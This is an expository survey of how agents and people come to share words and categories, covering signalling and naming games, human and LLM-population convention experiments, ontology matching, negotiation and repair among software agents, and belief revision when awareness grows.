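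### Too few signals, and new ones

If there are more signals than states, Skyrms's simulated learners still communicate perfectly, often with synonyms. If there are fewer, the signals have to group states together. Suppose the river can be high, normal or low, but there are still only two flags and two acts, with these payoffs:

| | High | Normal | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the intake | 1 | 1 − e | 0 |
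| Open the intake | 0 | e | 1 |

If e = 0.8, the players do best with one flag for "high" and the other for "normal or low". Their average payoff is then 0.93 if the states are equally common, compared with 0.73 if they group "normal" with "high". If e = 0.2, these figures are reversed. The payoffs therefore determine whether a normal river counts as the same kind of thing as a high one, even though the river is the same in both cases.

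Players can also get stuck in more ways when the game is more complicated. Suppose there are three states, three flags and a correct act for each state, but the gatekeeper raises red for both "high" and "normal", and either blue or green for "low". The farmer closes the intake for red and opens it for the other two. They succeed two-thirds of the time, and neither can do better by changing only their own behavior, even though three flags are enough to succeed every time.

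Alexander, Skyrms and Zabell (2012), in *Inventing new signals*, let the sender create signals. Each of the gatekeeper's urns holds an extra ball marked "new". When the gatekeeper draws it, he raises a flag that neither player has used before, and the farmer, who has no urn for it, acts at random. If they succeed, they keep the flag and reinforce its use, and if they fail, they forget it. An urn with n other balls produces a new signal with probability 1/(n + 1), so invention is common at first and becomes rare. An urn that contains only the "new" ball always produces a new signal, so the players can start with no signals. If every act succeeded in every state, signals would multiply according to the Chinese restaurant process.

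Inventing new signals helps players avoid traps like the one with red. The gatekeeper might try a yellow flag when the river is normal. The farmer has a one in three chance of choosing the right act, and if he does, "normal" begins to have its own signal.

Players may also have to discover the states they are signalling about. *Signaling in an Unknown World* cites a 2014 result by Alexander that communication cannot easily emerge and persist if new states keep appearing at a constant rate. In the paper's own model, new states appear less and less often.

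### Whether words follow natural kinds

In these games, all wrong acts usually have the same payoff. In a similarity-maximising game, an act that is right for one state does nearly as well in a similar state. Suppose the river has ten equally common levels, the farmer chooses one of ten sluice settings, and the payoff is 10 minus the distance between the level and the setting. With a single word for all levels, the highest possible average payoff is 7.5. With one word for levels 1 to 5 and another for 6 to 10, it is 8.8. The best categories are unbroken ranges, like the convex regions in Gärdenfors's theory, but here they result from the payoffs.

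O'Connor (2014), in *Evolving Perceptual Categories*, used such games to ask how closely an animal's categories should match the structure of the world. She concluded that animals evolve to group states in which similar actions have similar results. The world therefore shapes their categories only through the results of their actions.

O'Connor's later paper *Games and Kinds* (2016) applied this to language. Many philosophers think of natural kinds as clusters of things whose properties tend to occur together, and expect useful words to pick out these clusters. O'Connor argues that words can fail to do this, and that even words that group similar things may be partly conventional. If rivers vary evenly in temperature and flow, for example, a community with two words for rivers might use them for warm and cold or for fast and slow, and both vocabularies could work equally well.

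Her more important objection is that words exist to help people act, and successful action may depend on something other than clusters. Suppose the water level is 1, 2 or 3 when a dam is shut, and 7, 8 or 9 when it is releasing water. The levels form two obvious clusters, but the farmer has to move a pump when the water reaches level 8. If all six levels are equally common, two words that follow the clusters let the farmer act correctly five times out of six. Two words that divide the levels between 7 and 8 let him act correctly every time, even though they split a cluster.

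Someone who expects words to track real kinds can reply that people use the same word for many purposes. Things in a cluster share many properties, so what we learn about a few will often be true of the rest. Suppose the two words in the river example also have to serve a neighbour who must act at level 3 and another who must act at level 7. If the words follow the clusters, people act correctly in 16 of the 18 combinations of person and level, compared with 15 if the words divide the levels at the farmer's threshold. The case for following clusters gets stronger as the uses of a word become more varied. But this is still an argument from payoffs, and O'Connor points out that clusters do not support successful generalisation as straightforwardly as some versions of the cluster view assume.

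She also notes that her opponents can retreat to promiscuous realism, the view that the world contains many overlapping kinds and different purposes pick out different ones. This is a reasonable position, but accepting it means giving up the hope that reality will bring everyone to the same words, because a farmer's categories and an angler's can both be real and still not match.

### The naming game and the category game

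Signalling games usually have two fixed roles, but in the larger populations that the computer scientist Luc Steels studied in the 1990s, agents meet in pairs and take turns speaking. In the simplest version of his naming game, which Baronchelli and colleagues introduced in 2006, everyone needs a name for one object, and each agent keeps a list of the names it has heard. The speaker says a name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the name is new to the hearer, the hearer adds it to its list. If the hearer already has the name, both agents delete every other name from their lists.

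Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal need a name for a tributary, and none of them can see what the whole group is doing. Ann invents "Alder" and says it to Ben, who adds it to his list of names. Cal, whose list is empty, then invents "Birch" and says it to Ben, who now has both names. When Ben next speaks to Ann, he happens to choose "Alder". She knows it, so Ben forgets "Birch". Ann then says "Alder" to Cal, who adds it to the list. When Cal later says "Alder" to Ben, who knows it, Cal forgets "Birch", and all three have only "Alder". The group could easily have settled on "Birch" if Ben had chosen it when he spoke to Ann.

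These agents agree on a name for something they can already pick out. In 2005, Steels and Tony Belpaeme asked whether agents could also come to share colour categories. Each agent saw several colours at once and looked for a category that fitted one of them and none of the others. If it couldn't find one, it added a category or adjusted an existing one. Agents that did only this learned to tell colours apart, but their categories differed. In another version, the speaker also named its category and the hearer guessed which colour the speaker meant. Both then strengthened or weakened their words and categories depending on whether the guess was right. This made categories much more alike within a population, though separate populations could still develop different ones.

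The category game, which Puglisi, Baronchelli and Loreto introduced in 2008, combines this with the naming game. Each agent starts with one category that covers a whole range, such as water temperatures on a scale from 0 to 1. Two agents, a speaker and a hearer, see two temperatures, say 0.3 and 0.7, and the speaker has to name the second. Both temperatures fall into the speaker's only category, so it divides the category at 0.5 and invents a word for the upper part. The hearer doesn't know the word, so the speaker points to 0.7 and the hearer adds the word to its own category for that temperature. In later rounds, a hearer who knows the word guesses which temperature the speaker means. If the guess is right, both agents delete any other words for that category.

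Each agent ends up with many narrow categories, and their boundaries differ from agent to agent. But each agent uses one word for several neighbouring categories, and the boundaries between words match closely across the population. The agents therefore agree mainly on the coarse categories they talk about, and can still make different private distinctions.

In 2010, Baronchelli and colleagues gave simulated agents the human ability to distinguish hues, which is finer in some parts of the spectrum than in others. Separate populations of these agents developed more similar colour words than populations whose agents could distinguish all hues equally well. Even a weak bias in perception can therefore make separate populations' categories more similar without determining what those categories are.

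### Large groups of people

*Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations* (Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola, 2021) tested whether large groups are less predictable than small ones, as they might be if more people bring more ideas. The 1,480 participants, all native English speakers in the United States, were split into 80 pairs and 15 groups of each larger size (6, 8, 24 and 50 people).

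The researchers made a series of 1,500 unfamiliar shapes that changed smoothly from one to the next, with no natural boundaries. In each round, two randomly paired members of a group saw the same three shapes, and the speaker typed a label of up to six characters for one of them. Each player earned ten cents if the hearer picked the right shape and lost one cent otherwise. The three shapes were at least 75 steps apart, and nobody saw the same shape twice, so a player who reused a label had to apply it to a range of shapes. Everyone played at least 100 rounds.

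Players came up with nearly 5,000 labels. Different pairs settled on very different vocabularies and divided up the shapes differently. The average overlap between pairs' vocabularies, measured as the number of labels that two pairs shared divided by the number that either used, was only 6%. For groups of 50, the overlap was 50%, and these groups also put the boundaries between categories in similar places. Giving pairs more rounds only entrenched their own systems further.

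Guilbeault and colleagues explain this by critical mass, the share of a group that must use a label before it spreads to everyone. Some labels, such as "crab" and "bunny", occurred to many people independently, but most occurred to very few. Suppose critical mass is a quarter of the group, and that 40% of people would think of "crab" but only 5% would think of a rarer label. In a group of 50, "crab" has about a 99% chance of reaching critical mass, and the rarer label has less than one chance in a million. In a pair, one person is enough, so the rarer label has nearly a 10% chance. Since there are thousands of rare labels, most pairs will adopt some of them.

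Another explanation is that "crab" simply describes the shape better. To test this, the researchers ran six more groups of 24 in which 37% were confederates who used rare labels. For the shapes that people usually called "crab", the confederates said "sumo". "Sumo" beat "crab" in all six groups, although "crab" appeared in every one, so a label's popularity can matter more than how well it fits. The six groups' vocabularies also overlapped more, by 58% compared with 35% for ordinary groups of 24.

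The experiment helps explain why separate societies often have similar categories, but its participants spoke the same language and lived in the same country, so the same labels were likely to occur to them. The experiment with confederates suggests that large groups whose members start with different associations might converge just as reliably on different categories.

### Groups of language models

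In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play a naming game. Each population consisted of 24 copies of one model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama, all released in 2023 or 2024. In each interaction, two agents each chose one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw the results of its last five interactions but wasn't told that it belonged to a population.

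Agents based on each of the four models settled on a common letter, and populations of up to 200 agents did so too. Some letters won far more often than others, even with models that had no measurable preference at the start. The researchers call this collective bias, and traced how it arises in a simpler game with only Q and M. Agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, which was not significantly different from half, and 48.7% of the time in their second. They nearly always repeated their letter after a success and switched after a failure.

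By the third interaction, the model favored M over Q. Some agents had failed twice because they and their new partner had both switched letters after their first failure. Of these, agents that had just played Q and seen M switched to M 85% of the time, but those that had just played M and seen Q switched to Q only 45% of the time. Over the most likely histories, the chance of choosing M rose to 56%. Agents then saw M more often in successful interactions, which made them even more likely to choose it. Testing a single agent with no history would not reveal this bias.

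The researchers also added committed agents, which always used the losing letter, to populations that had already agreed on the other. In experiments with people, about 25% of the group has been enough to overturn a convention. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) for one version of Llama to 67% for another. Populations needed fewer committed agents to switch to the letter they favoured than to switch away from it. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

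### Whether the models were really negotiating

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, criticised the simulation because its code makes agents keep only the last name on which they matched, which tilts the game towards agreement. They added that the models' training data may include descriptions of such games, so the models might just be reproducing the results described there. When Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best strategy.

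In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that keeping a successful name is a standard rule of the naming game, and that it could even prevent a population from agreeing, because different pairs may settle on different names. They also found that every model they asked described the game as being against a single partner. An agent that knows the best move against one partner still can't tell which letter a whole population will choose, and that knowledge doesn't explain why a small minority can change that choice. Prior knowledge may explain why models try to coordinate, but it explains collective bias poorly.

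Later experiments support part of each side's case. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a similar game with twelve small open models, ten of which usually formed conventions. Six did so as early as the test could detect. In the five of these with complete records, both agents chose the first name in the list in each of the first twenty interactions, so they matched without negotiating.

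But all of them had seen the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own random order, those five models still settled on a common name, but took 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50. So the agents did need to interact, though a shared preference for certain names still helped them agree faster than in a standard naming game without such preferences, which took a median of 2,076 interactions. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled their lists, so the order of the names can't explain their results.

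Bin Tareaf could estimate a critical mass, the smallest share of a group that can change its convention, for seven models. None of the estimates fell within the 21–25% found in people. Two were 20%, and the other five were 30% or more. The models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the strongest models may behave differently. Still, the results show that groups of models are an unreliable guide to how easily a minority could change a human convention.

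Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, found that models can reach agreement even when there are no points to win. In the paper's mathematical model, each agent has a probability of saying each word, and a listener moves a fraction α of the way towards whatever word it hears. Suppose every agent is equally likely to say "dog" or "cat", and α = 0.2. A listener who hears "dog" moves from 50% to 60%, and is then more likely to say "dog" to someone else. The speaker's random choice of a word starts this movement towards agreement. If agents could send each other their exact probabilities instead of a single word, they would all stay at 50%.

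One such message changes the average probability by 1.25 percentage points among 8 agents, but by only 0.0125 points among 800. If only chance is at work, N agents take roughly N²/α² interactions to agree, which is 1,600 for the small group and 16 million for the large one. In the large group, that is long enough for even a slight preference for one word to decide the outcome. In Tanaka's experiments with GPT-4o, either word could win among 8 agents, but "cat" consistently won among 800.

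Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found the same effect of size with four models and eleven pairs of words. To study large populations, they measured how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, and simulated agents with those probabilities. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. This size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Interaction could also reverse a model's initial bias. Llama was initially more likely to choose "straight" than "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

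As in the experiment with "crab" and "bunny", large groups were predictable because their members started with the same leanings. Copies of one model are an extreme case of such shared leanings. But given "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" while those of GPT and Llama settled on "his", although the individual models had nearly identical preferences.

A population may not reach agreement if its members can only talk to their neighbours. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran 432 games with 16 agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, placed in eight different networks where each agent had three neighbours. In networks with tightly connected clusters, agents tended to settle on several local conventions. A longer memory made them settle faster in these networks, but more slowly in more evenly connected ones. A group may therefore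 stop changing its words without having agreed on them.

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, also object that experimenters usually tell the agents what to want. If the prompt offers points for matching and asks agents to maximise their points, we should expect them to learn to match, and we don't find out which conventions they would form for reasons of their own. They propose that a pattern is a norm only if members of the group maintain it by affecting something the others act as if they care about, and if similar groups could have settled on a different pattern. The letters in the original experiment meet this definition, but the words in Flint and colleagues' largest populations don't, because those populations always choose the same word.

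### What the players share before the first round

The players in a signalling game need common interests but not a common language. The gatekeeper and the farmer both gain when the farmer chooses correctly, and both can tell when that happens. If the gatekeeper wanted the farmer's field to flood, the two would no longer be rewarded for the same choices. Tanaka's agents had no payoffs, but they all chose from the same two words and were copies of a model that readily imitates the text it is given.

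Players must also be able to perceive the same things. In the category game, both agents perceive the same temperatures, and in the experiment with people, both partners saw the same three shapes. Pointing works only because the hearer can see what the speaker is pointing at.

The rules also come from outside. Someone has decided who speaks, what counts as a signal and what happens after a success. Barrett and Skyrms, in *Self-assembling Games*, try to explain some of this by showing how simple games could evolve from ritualised decisions and then combine into more complex ones. And even a group that agrees on every word may not agree on how its concepts are related. mOeX, a research team that studies how knowledge evolves, notes that naming-game experiments have looked at whether agents use "chair" or "seat" for the same concept, but not at how a chair relates to a seat with four legs. (Agents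 with explicit logical ontologies can negotiate relations of this kind.)

This suggests a practical way to give the seventh number in the river's AI monitoring system a shared name, even if the regulator doesn't know what the number measures. The system could send a signal whenever the number drifts, and the regulator could try different responses, such as inspecting a sewer or closing a sluice. Both could keep whatever worked. But they would have to agree on what counts as a success, and they use different measures of the river's health.

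## How agents revise their ontologies after a disagreement

Players in the naming and category games change their words and the boundaries of their categories. Agents that write their ontologies in logic can also change the relations between their concepts. When two such agents disagree, they can translate between their ontologies, teach each other the concepts they lack, or change the concepts they already have.

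### Translating between ontologies

Ontology matching means finding correspondences between the concepts of two ontologies. Inria (2024), the French research institute behind mOeX, defines a correspondence as one item from each ontology and a relation between them, such as equivalence, inclusion or disjointness. For example, the farmer's "flood" might be equivalent to the regulator's "flow above 40 cubic metres per second", and the angler's "trout water" might be included in the regulator's "clean river".

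Programs can find many correspondences automatically, though their success varies. *Open Ontologies* (2026) presents a system that proposed correspondences with 96.3% precision, meaning that this share of them was correct, on a standard test with anatomical terms. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of correct correspondences found, was 0.832, which implies that it found about 73% of them. On a test with ontologies about academic conferences, its F1 score was only 0.438. *AgentMap* (2026) uses several language-model agents to look for concepts that include others as well as concepts that are equivalent, which helps when one ontology is more detailed than the other.

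Even a perfect set of correspondences changes neither ontology. Bourahla, Atencia and Euzenat (2021) point out in *Knowledge Improvement and Diversity under Interaction-Driven Adaptation of Learned Ontologies* that matching lets agents understand other agents' concepts only through concepts they already have. If the regulator's closest concept to the AI monitoring system's seventh number is "measurement of the river", that is the best available translation, and it is true but too general to be useful.

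Translating between ontologies is enough for some purposes. A seller who considers a tomato a vegetable and a buyer who considers it a fruit can still agree on a price. But agents that have to act together may need to classify things the same way, and then at least one of them has to revise its ontology.

### Teaching a missing concept

In *ANEMONE* (2006), van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues introduced a system in which agents teach each other concepts as the need arises, which they described more fully in *Ontology negotiation in heterogeneous multi-agent systems* (2007). They tested it with four agents, each of which sorted news articles by a different publisher's topics. Yahoo's agent had a topic for the NBA, the American basketball league, while the agent for another publisher, Moreover, had one for basketball. Nobody could translate every topic in advance, because publishers kept adding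 temporary ones such as "Asian Tsunami Disaster".

The agents first try to communicate normally. If the hearer doesn't know a concept, the speaker defines it using concepts they share, for example by stating that business news is separate from sports and science news. If the hearer can't determine from the definition how the new concept relates to all of its own concepts, the speaker sends examples of articles that belong to the new concept and articles that don't. The agents leave this step until last because it takes the most computation.

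The hearer runs its own classifiers on the examples. A classifier for an equivalent concept should accept all the positive examples and reject all the negative ones, while a classifier for a broader concept should also accept some of the negative ones. When Yahoo's agent taught "NBA" to Moreover's agent, Moreover's basketball classifier accepted every NBA article but rejected only 51% of the others. Moreover's agent correctly concluded that NBA news is a kind of basketball news.

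Because classifiers make mistakes, the agents don't require perfect scores. A concept counts as equivalent if its classifier gets at least 75% of both the positive and the negative examples right, and as separate if it accepts no more than 40% of the positive ones. When Yahoo's agent taught "Sports", the tennis classifier accepted 27% of the examples, so Moreover's agent concluded that tennis was not a sport. Van Diggelen and colleagues think this was probably wrong, though they note that Yahoo's sports news may not have covered tennis. The 40% threshold makes such mistakes likely, because if 27% of sports articles were about tennis, even a perfect tennis classifier would accept only 27% of them.

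Agents could also avoid misunderstandings by being vague, since an agent that describes everything as an "article" is never wrong. ANEMONE therefore has the hearer ask for more detail when a message may be too general. Yahoo's agent first described its NBA news as "Sports", and taught Moreover's agent the narrower concept only when asked for more detail.

ANEMONE adds concepts to an agent's ontology but never changes the original ones, because the agent uses those to store its knowledge. The agent uses learned concepts only to communicate. Moreover's agent therefore files an NBA article under "Basketball", without recording the distinction it has just learned. Bourahla and colleagues add that ANEMONE doesn't help two agents that use the same name for a concept but understand it differently.

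Language-model agents can negotiate in a similar way. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes agents that use ordinary language to agree on the meaning of data fields, units and expected results, then record the agreement in a document. Later exchanges follow the document, so fewer need a language model to interpret them. If something goes wrong, the agents return to ordinary language and revise the document.

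### Repairing a faulty translation

Agents can also start with bad translations and improve them through use. In *Evolving knowledge through negotiation*, Euzenat (2018) argues that a sender can't know how much context a message needs, especially when the reader is unknown. People solve this through dialogue, because a misunderstanding shows them what context was missing. Euzenat wanted programs to use failures in the same way.

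Euzenat (2014) tested this in *First experiments in cultural alignment repair (extended version)*. In the simplest example, every object is black or white, a triangle or a square, and small or large. One agent sorts objects by size and then shape, and another by colour and then size. They begin with random correspondences, such as "small" = "black".

Suppose the second agent asks the first to classify a small black triangle. The first answers "small triangle", which the second translates as "black". The object is black, so the exchange succeeds even though the correspondence is wrong. The same translation would fail for a small white triangle.

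The agents can then delete the correspondence, or keep only the half that the failure hasn't contradicted, that all black things are small. They can also keep this half and add a weaker claim, that small things belong to some class broader than "black".

Euzenat ran each method ten times with four agents, four features and 2,000 exchanges. All three methods removed every contradiction between the ontologies and their correspondences, and eventually ended the failures. Deletion was the fastest, at about 400 exchanges, but it left only six correspondences, one for each pair of agents. Each only equated one agent's class of all objects with the other's. Their accuracy, again measured by an F score, fell from 0.20 to 0.16.

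The third method took about 1,330 exchanges, kept an average of 12.7 correspondences and raised the score to 0.23. Two existing repair programs, which could examine all the ontologies at once, scored 0.26. So agents can stop misunderstanding each other because they no longer convey anything. In Euzenat's follow-up, *Interaction-based ontology alignment repair with expansion and relaxation*, agents could propose new correspondences to replace the ones they dropped and give less precise answers. They came much closer to the full set of correct correspondences and kept no incorrect ones.

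### The rock and the lion

Bourahla and colleagues had agents change their ontologies, whereas Euzenat's agents changed only their translations. In their example, agents decide whether to hunt, collect or leave each object they meet. Every object has one correct decision, which the agents don't know at first. They can see whether the object can move, has sharp nails and has eyes.

Each agent first learns from a few examples labelled with the correct decisions. Agent A learns from a rock (leave), a tiger (leave) and a rabbit (hunt). It forms a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to a decision. A first checks whether the object can move, and leaves it if it can't. If it can, A checks for sharp nails and hunts the object only if it has none. Agent B learns from a rabbit (hunt) and a tree (leave), and decides to hunt anything with eyes and leave everything else.

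The agents then turn their trees into ontologies written in a description logic, a logic for stating which classes include, exclude or overlap others. Each answer to a question in the tree becomes a class. Agent A has the classes "cannot move" and "can move", and divides "can move" into things with and without sharp nails. Agent B has only "has eyes" and "has no eyes".

In each round, two agents chosen at random make decisions about a sample of objects, and each receives one point per correct decision. They then compare their decisions about one object. For example, agents A and B both leave a rock, A because it can't move and B because it has no eyes. Neither changes its ontology, since they agree on what to do.

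They disagree about a lion. A leaves it because it can move and has sharp nails, but B hunts it because it has eyes. The agent with the lower payoff has to give way. If that is B, it asks A how A defines the class that contains the lion, and uses the answer to split its own class "has eyes":

| B's new classes | Decision |
|---|---|
| Has eyes, can move and has sharp nails | Leave |
| Has eyes, but cannot move or has no sharp nails | Hunt |

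B now leaves lions and tigers alone but still hunts rabbits. It has adopted a distinction from A without copying A's ontology, and it still looks for eyes first.

Three yes-or-no properties allow eight kinds of object. A and B agreed on four of these before they discussed the lion, and on five afterwards. Suppose A continues to have the higher payoff. If they next meet a stuffed rabbit, which has eyes but can't move, B splits its class again and they agree on seven kinds. If they then meet a worm, which can move but has neither eyes nor nails, another split brings them to agreement on all eight, so they make the same decision about every object. But apart from the class of all objects, none of A's classes has the same members as any of B's.

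### Agreement, accuracy and lost knowledge

Bourahla and colleagues ran 5,400 simulations of 40,000 rounds each. They varied the number of agents, properties and possible decisions, as well as how many examples the agents learned from and how many objects counted towards the payoff. Agreement approached 100%, and the average accuracy of the agents' decisions rose from 0.56 to 0.79.

In about 91% of the runs, the agents still had different ontologies at the end. More properties gave them more ways to reach the same decisions. With three properties, an average of 33% of the larger ontology's classes had no equivalent in the other agent's ontology, compared with 60% when there were five. Agents that have to act together may therefore need much less agreement than a common ontology would require. (Merging ontologies by vote, by contrast, gives everyone the same one.)

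Accuracy fell in 189 runs, or 3.5% of the total, nearly all of them with small groups:

| Number of agents | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Runs in which accuracy fell (of 1,080) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 141 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 44 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0 |

Agents can lose correct knowledge when they revise their ontologies. Suppose A is wrong only about wolves and B only about hares. The sample for one round includes hares but no wolves, so A gets the higher payoff. If the two agents then discuss wolves, B, which has the lower payoff, gives up its correct decision for A's wrong one. With eight kinds of object, their average accuracy falls from 87.5% to about 81%. The payoff reflects an agent's performance on the whole sample, so it may be poor evidence about the object in dispute. B can also change its decisions about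 objects they never discussed, because a split may affect several kinds at once. For example, the split after the stuffed rabbit also made B leave stuffed lions.

With only two agents, the correct decision about wolves is then permanently lost, because neither agent keeps the examples it learned from. In a larger group, some other agent probably still knows it. Even if that agent has a low payoff, it can correct its other mistakes, earn a higher payoff later and spread the correct decision. Larger samples also help. Accuracy fell in 84 runs when the samples contained 20% of the objects, but in only 13 when they contained 80%.

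These simulations were unusually hard because the correct decisions were random, so an agent could learn nothing about one object from another. Real categories have patterns, and on a dataset of real animals, accuracy reached 95% with two agents and 98% with twenty. This was about as accurate as A-MAIL, an earlier system in which agents keep their examples and use them to argue about how to classify things. Bourahla and colleagues call the comparison only indicative, because the two kinds of agent have different information.

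### Who should give way

The payoff rule matters because it usually makes the less accurate agent change. In *Value-sensitive knowledge evolution*, agents instead used values such as independence, novelty, authority and mastery to decide who should change. Novelty favours rare knowledge, while mastery favours knowledge that has worked. The agents' accuracy didn't improve unless they valued mastery. Under some conditions, independence made them agree faster and novelty kept their knowledge more diverse, but both greatly reduced accuracy. Authority had no significant effect. So agents can agree without learning more about the world, and they need some feedback from the world to do both.

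Inria summarises other experiments by the mOeX team in which new generations of agents learned from older ones. This raised accuracy beyond what agents achieved by talking only within their own generation, even when the teachers weren't selected for being especially good. Talking for long enough within a generation could also make up for not selecting the teachers. The agents' knowledge became less diverse but not uniform.

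The team has also studied agents with several tasks and limited memory. These agents could specialise and become accurate at some tasks or learn to agree with each other, but apparently not both. This is a problem for groups like the farmer and the angler, who are useful to each other partly because they know different things. A diverse group might also cope better with a sudden change in its environment, but the team has not yet shown this.

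### Language models with an explicit ontology

In 2026, several research groups built systems in which language-model agents write and revise an explicit ontology. These agents usually revise it because they have failed at a task, not because they disagree with another agent. *EvoOntology* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that answer questions using databases and files. The agents' ontology links terms such as "revenue" to where the relevant data are stored, and records rules for using each term and evidence for each link.

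Another agent looks for recurring patterns in past attempts and proposes changes to the ontology. The system tries the same tasks with the old and new versions, and keeps a change only if it improves the score by at least a set margin. On research tasks about company filings, four models averaged 69.5% accuracy without an ontology, 81.8% with the initial one and 89.5% after revision. When the system accepted every proposed change, the average was 78.3%, which was worse than with the initial ontology.

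EvoOntology's test is more direct than the payoff rule in the hunting example. Under that rule, A's definition wins because A did better on the whole sample, even if A is wrong about the disputed object. EvoOntology tests the proposed change itself, so it's less likely to replace something correct just because the source of the change has a good record. However, it has to repeat the tasks for every proposal.

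The four models started with the same ontology but ended with different ones. Any two models shared at most 62% of their combined terms. Chong and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other terms may be different names for the same concepts. But models were at least 5.7 percentage points less accurate with an ontology revised for another model than with their own. The best concepts for a task therefore depend partly on which agent uses them, even when the data are the same.

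In *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a language model as a judge that proposes adding, deleting or modifying concepts, relations or procedures after each round of practice. A logic program then checks the new ontology for contradictions, such as a class that could never have any members. On a trip-planning test, agents using DeepSeek-v4-flash met all the requirements 55.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for a standard agent and 51.5% for the best competing method. But the system freezes the ontology before the agents start new tasks, so they can't revise it if they meet something unexpected.

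People can also keep control of the changes. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes that agents collect recurring concepts that are missing from the ontology, and that experts approve any additions. Requiring approval would make the ontology easier to trust, but it would also slow down changes.

### Definitions need shared properties

B could use A's definition of the lion's class only because B could also see whether an animal moves and has sharp nails. If B couldn't see nails, lions and rabbits would look the same to it, and it would have to hunt both or leave both. Bourahla and colleagues acknowledge that all their agents had perfect shared knowledge of the objects' properties and the possible decisions from the start. The agents can combine properties into new classes, but they never learn to perceive a new property and can't add a decision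 such as "frighten it away".

The agents also share a standard of success, since every object has one correct decision for all of them. The farmer and the angler wouldn't share one if they had to decide whether to release water from a dam in July. Each could have an excellent record by their own standard, so comparing payoffs wouldn't show who should give way. The simulations also treat all mistakes as equally bad, although hunting a lion is much worse than failing to collect an apple.

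Euzenat's agents needed less in common. They had to see the same objects and ask each other for classifications, but each could ignore a different feature. The regulator could use this method with the AI monitoring system by first translating the alarm as "a pollutant is above its threshold", then dropping that translation if the alarm sounds while every pollutant is below its threshold. The regulator would stop misreading the alarm, but still wouldn't know what it meant.

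## How beliefs change when a new concept arrives

An agent in the hunting example that split a class in two only had to choose a decision for each half. An agent with degrees of belief also has to decide how probable each half is, and whether to change its other probabilities. Philosophers and economists study this problem under the name of awareness growth, which means becoming able to consider a possibility one could not consider before. Steele and Stefánsson use the term broadly in *Beyond Uncertainty*. For them, you are aware of a possibility if you could take it into account in the decision at hand without more evidence or reflection. The people who chose to build Iceland's first hydropower plant in 1904 were unaware that burning coal instead would warm the climate. Someone who forgets to consider health when choosing a career is also unaware of it in this sense, even though the concept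 is familiar.

### Why conditionalisation gives no answer

Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, gives the example of a friend, Jan, who may be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. Suppose you assign these probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If you learn that Jan is not a conservative, conditionalisation (Bayesian updating) divides the other two probabilities by 0.8, which gives 0.625 and 0.375 and keeps the ratio between them at 5 to 3.

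Now suppose you learn nothing about Jan but acquire the concept of a leftist, who is none of the three. Your probabilities already add up to 1, so none is left for the new possibility. You could start it at 0, but Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, shows that it would then stay there whatever you learned about Jan. After you learn E, the probability that Jan is a leftist is p(leftist and E) / p(E), and the numerator can't be more than p(leftist), which is 0.

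Adding a fourth possibility in this way is an *expansion*. In a *refinement*, an old possibility splits, as when you discover that liberals may be classical liberals or ordoliberals (who want the state to keep markets competitive). A refinement does leave you with probability to distribute, but conditionalisation doesn't determine how to divide the 0.5 between the two kinds of liberal.

### Keeping the old ratios

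In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule that they named reverse Bayesianism. If P gives your probabilities before your awareness grows and P⁺ gives them afterwards, then for any two of the old possibilities A and B,

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

If you decide to give "leftist" a probability of 0.2, the other three have to share 0.8 in the old proportions:

| | Liberal | Centrist | Conservative | Leftist |
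|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not considered |
| After | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

The name fits because conditionalisation can reverse the change. If you later learn that Jan is not a leftist, conditionalisation divides the three figures by 0.8, which restores your original probabilities. In a refinement, the old possibilities still cover everything, so they keep their old probabilities.

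The rule doesn't determine the 0.2 given to "leftist", which could be 0.01 or 0.9 without changing the ratios. It also doesn't determine how to split the 0.5 between the two kinds of liberal. So it is at most a partial theory of awareness growth, and its critics think the part it does cover is wrong.

### When the new possibility is evidence about the old ones

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, accept that the rule may be right in the setting Karni and Vierø had in mind, where each new state is inconsistent with all the old ones, but they object to it as a general requirement. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning you a surprise party. You now think an affair is less likely, relative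 to an ordinary warm friendship, than you did before, which seems reasonable.

Refinement can have the same effect. You are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and give each a 50% chance. Then you realise that the language may be simple or difficult. The cinema's owner has simple tastes, so you think there is an 80% chance that the language is simple. If you also think that a film in simple language has a 70% chance of being a thriller, and one in difficult language only a 30% chance, your probability for a thriller should rise to 62%.

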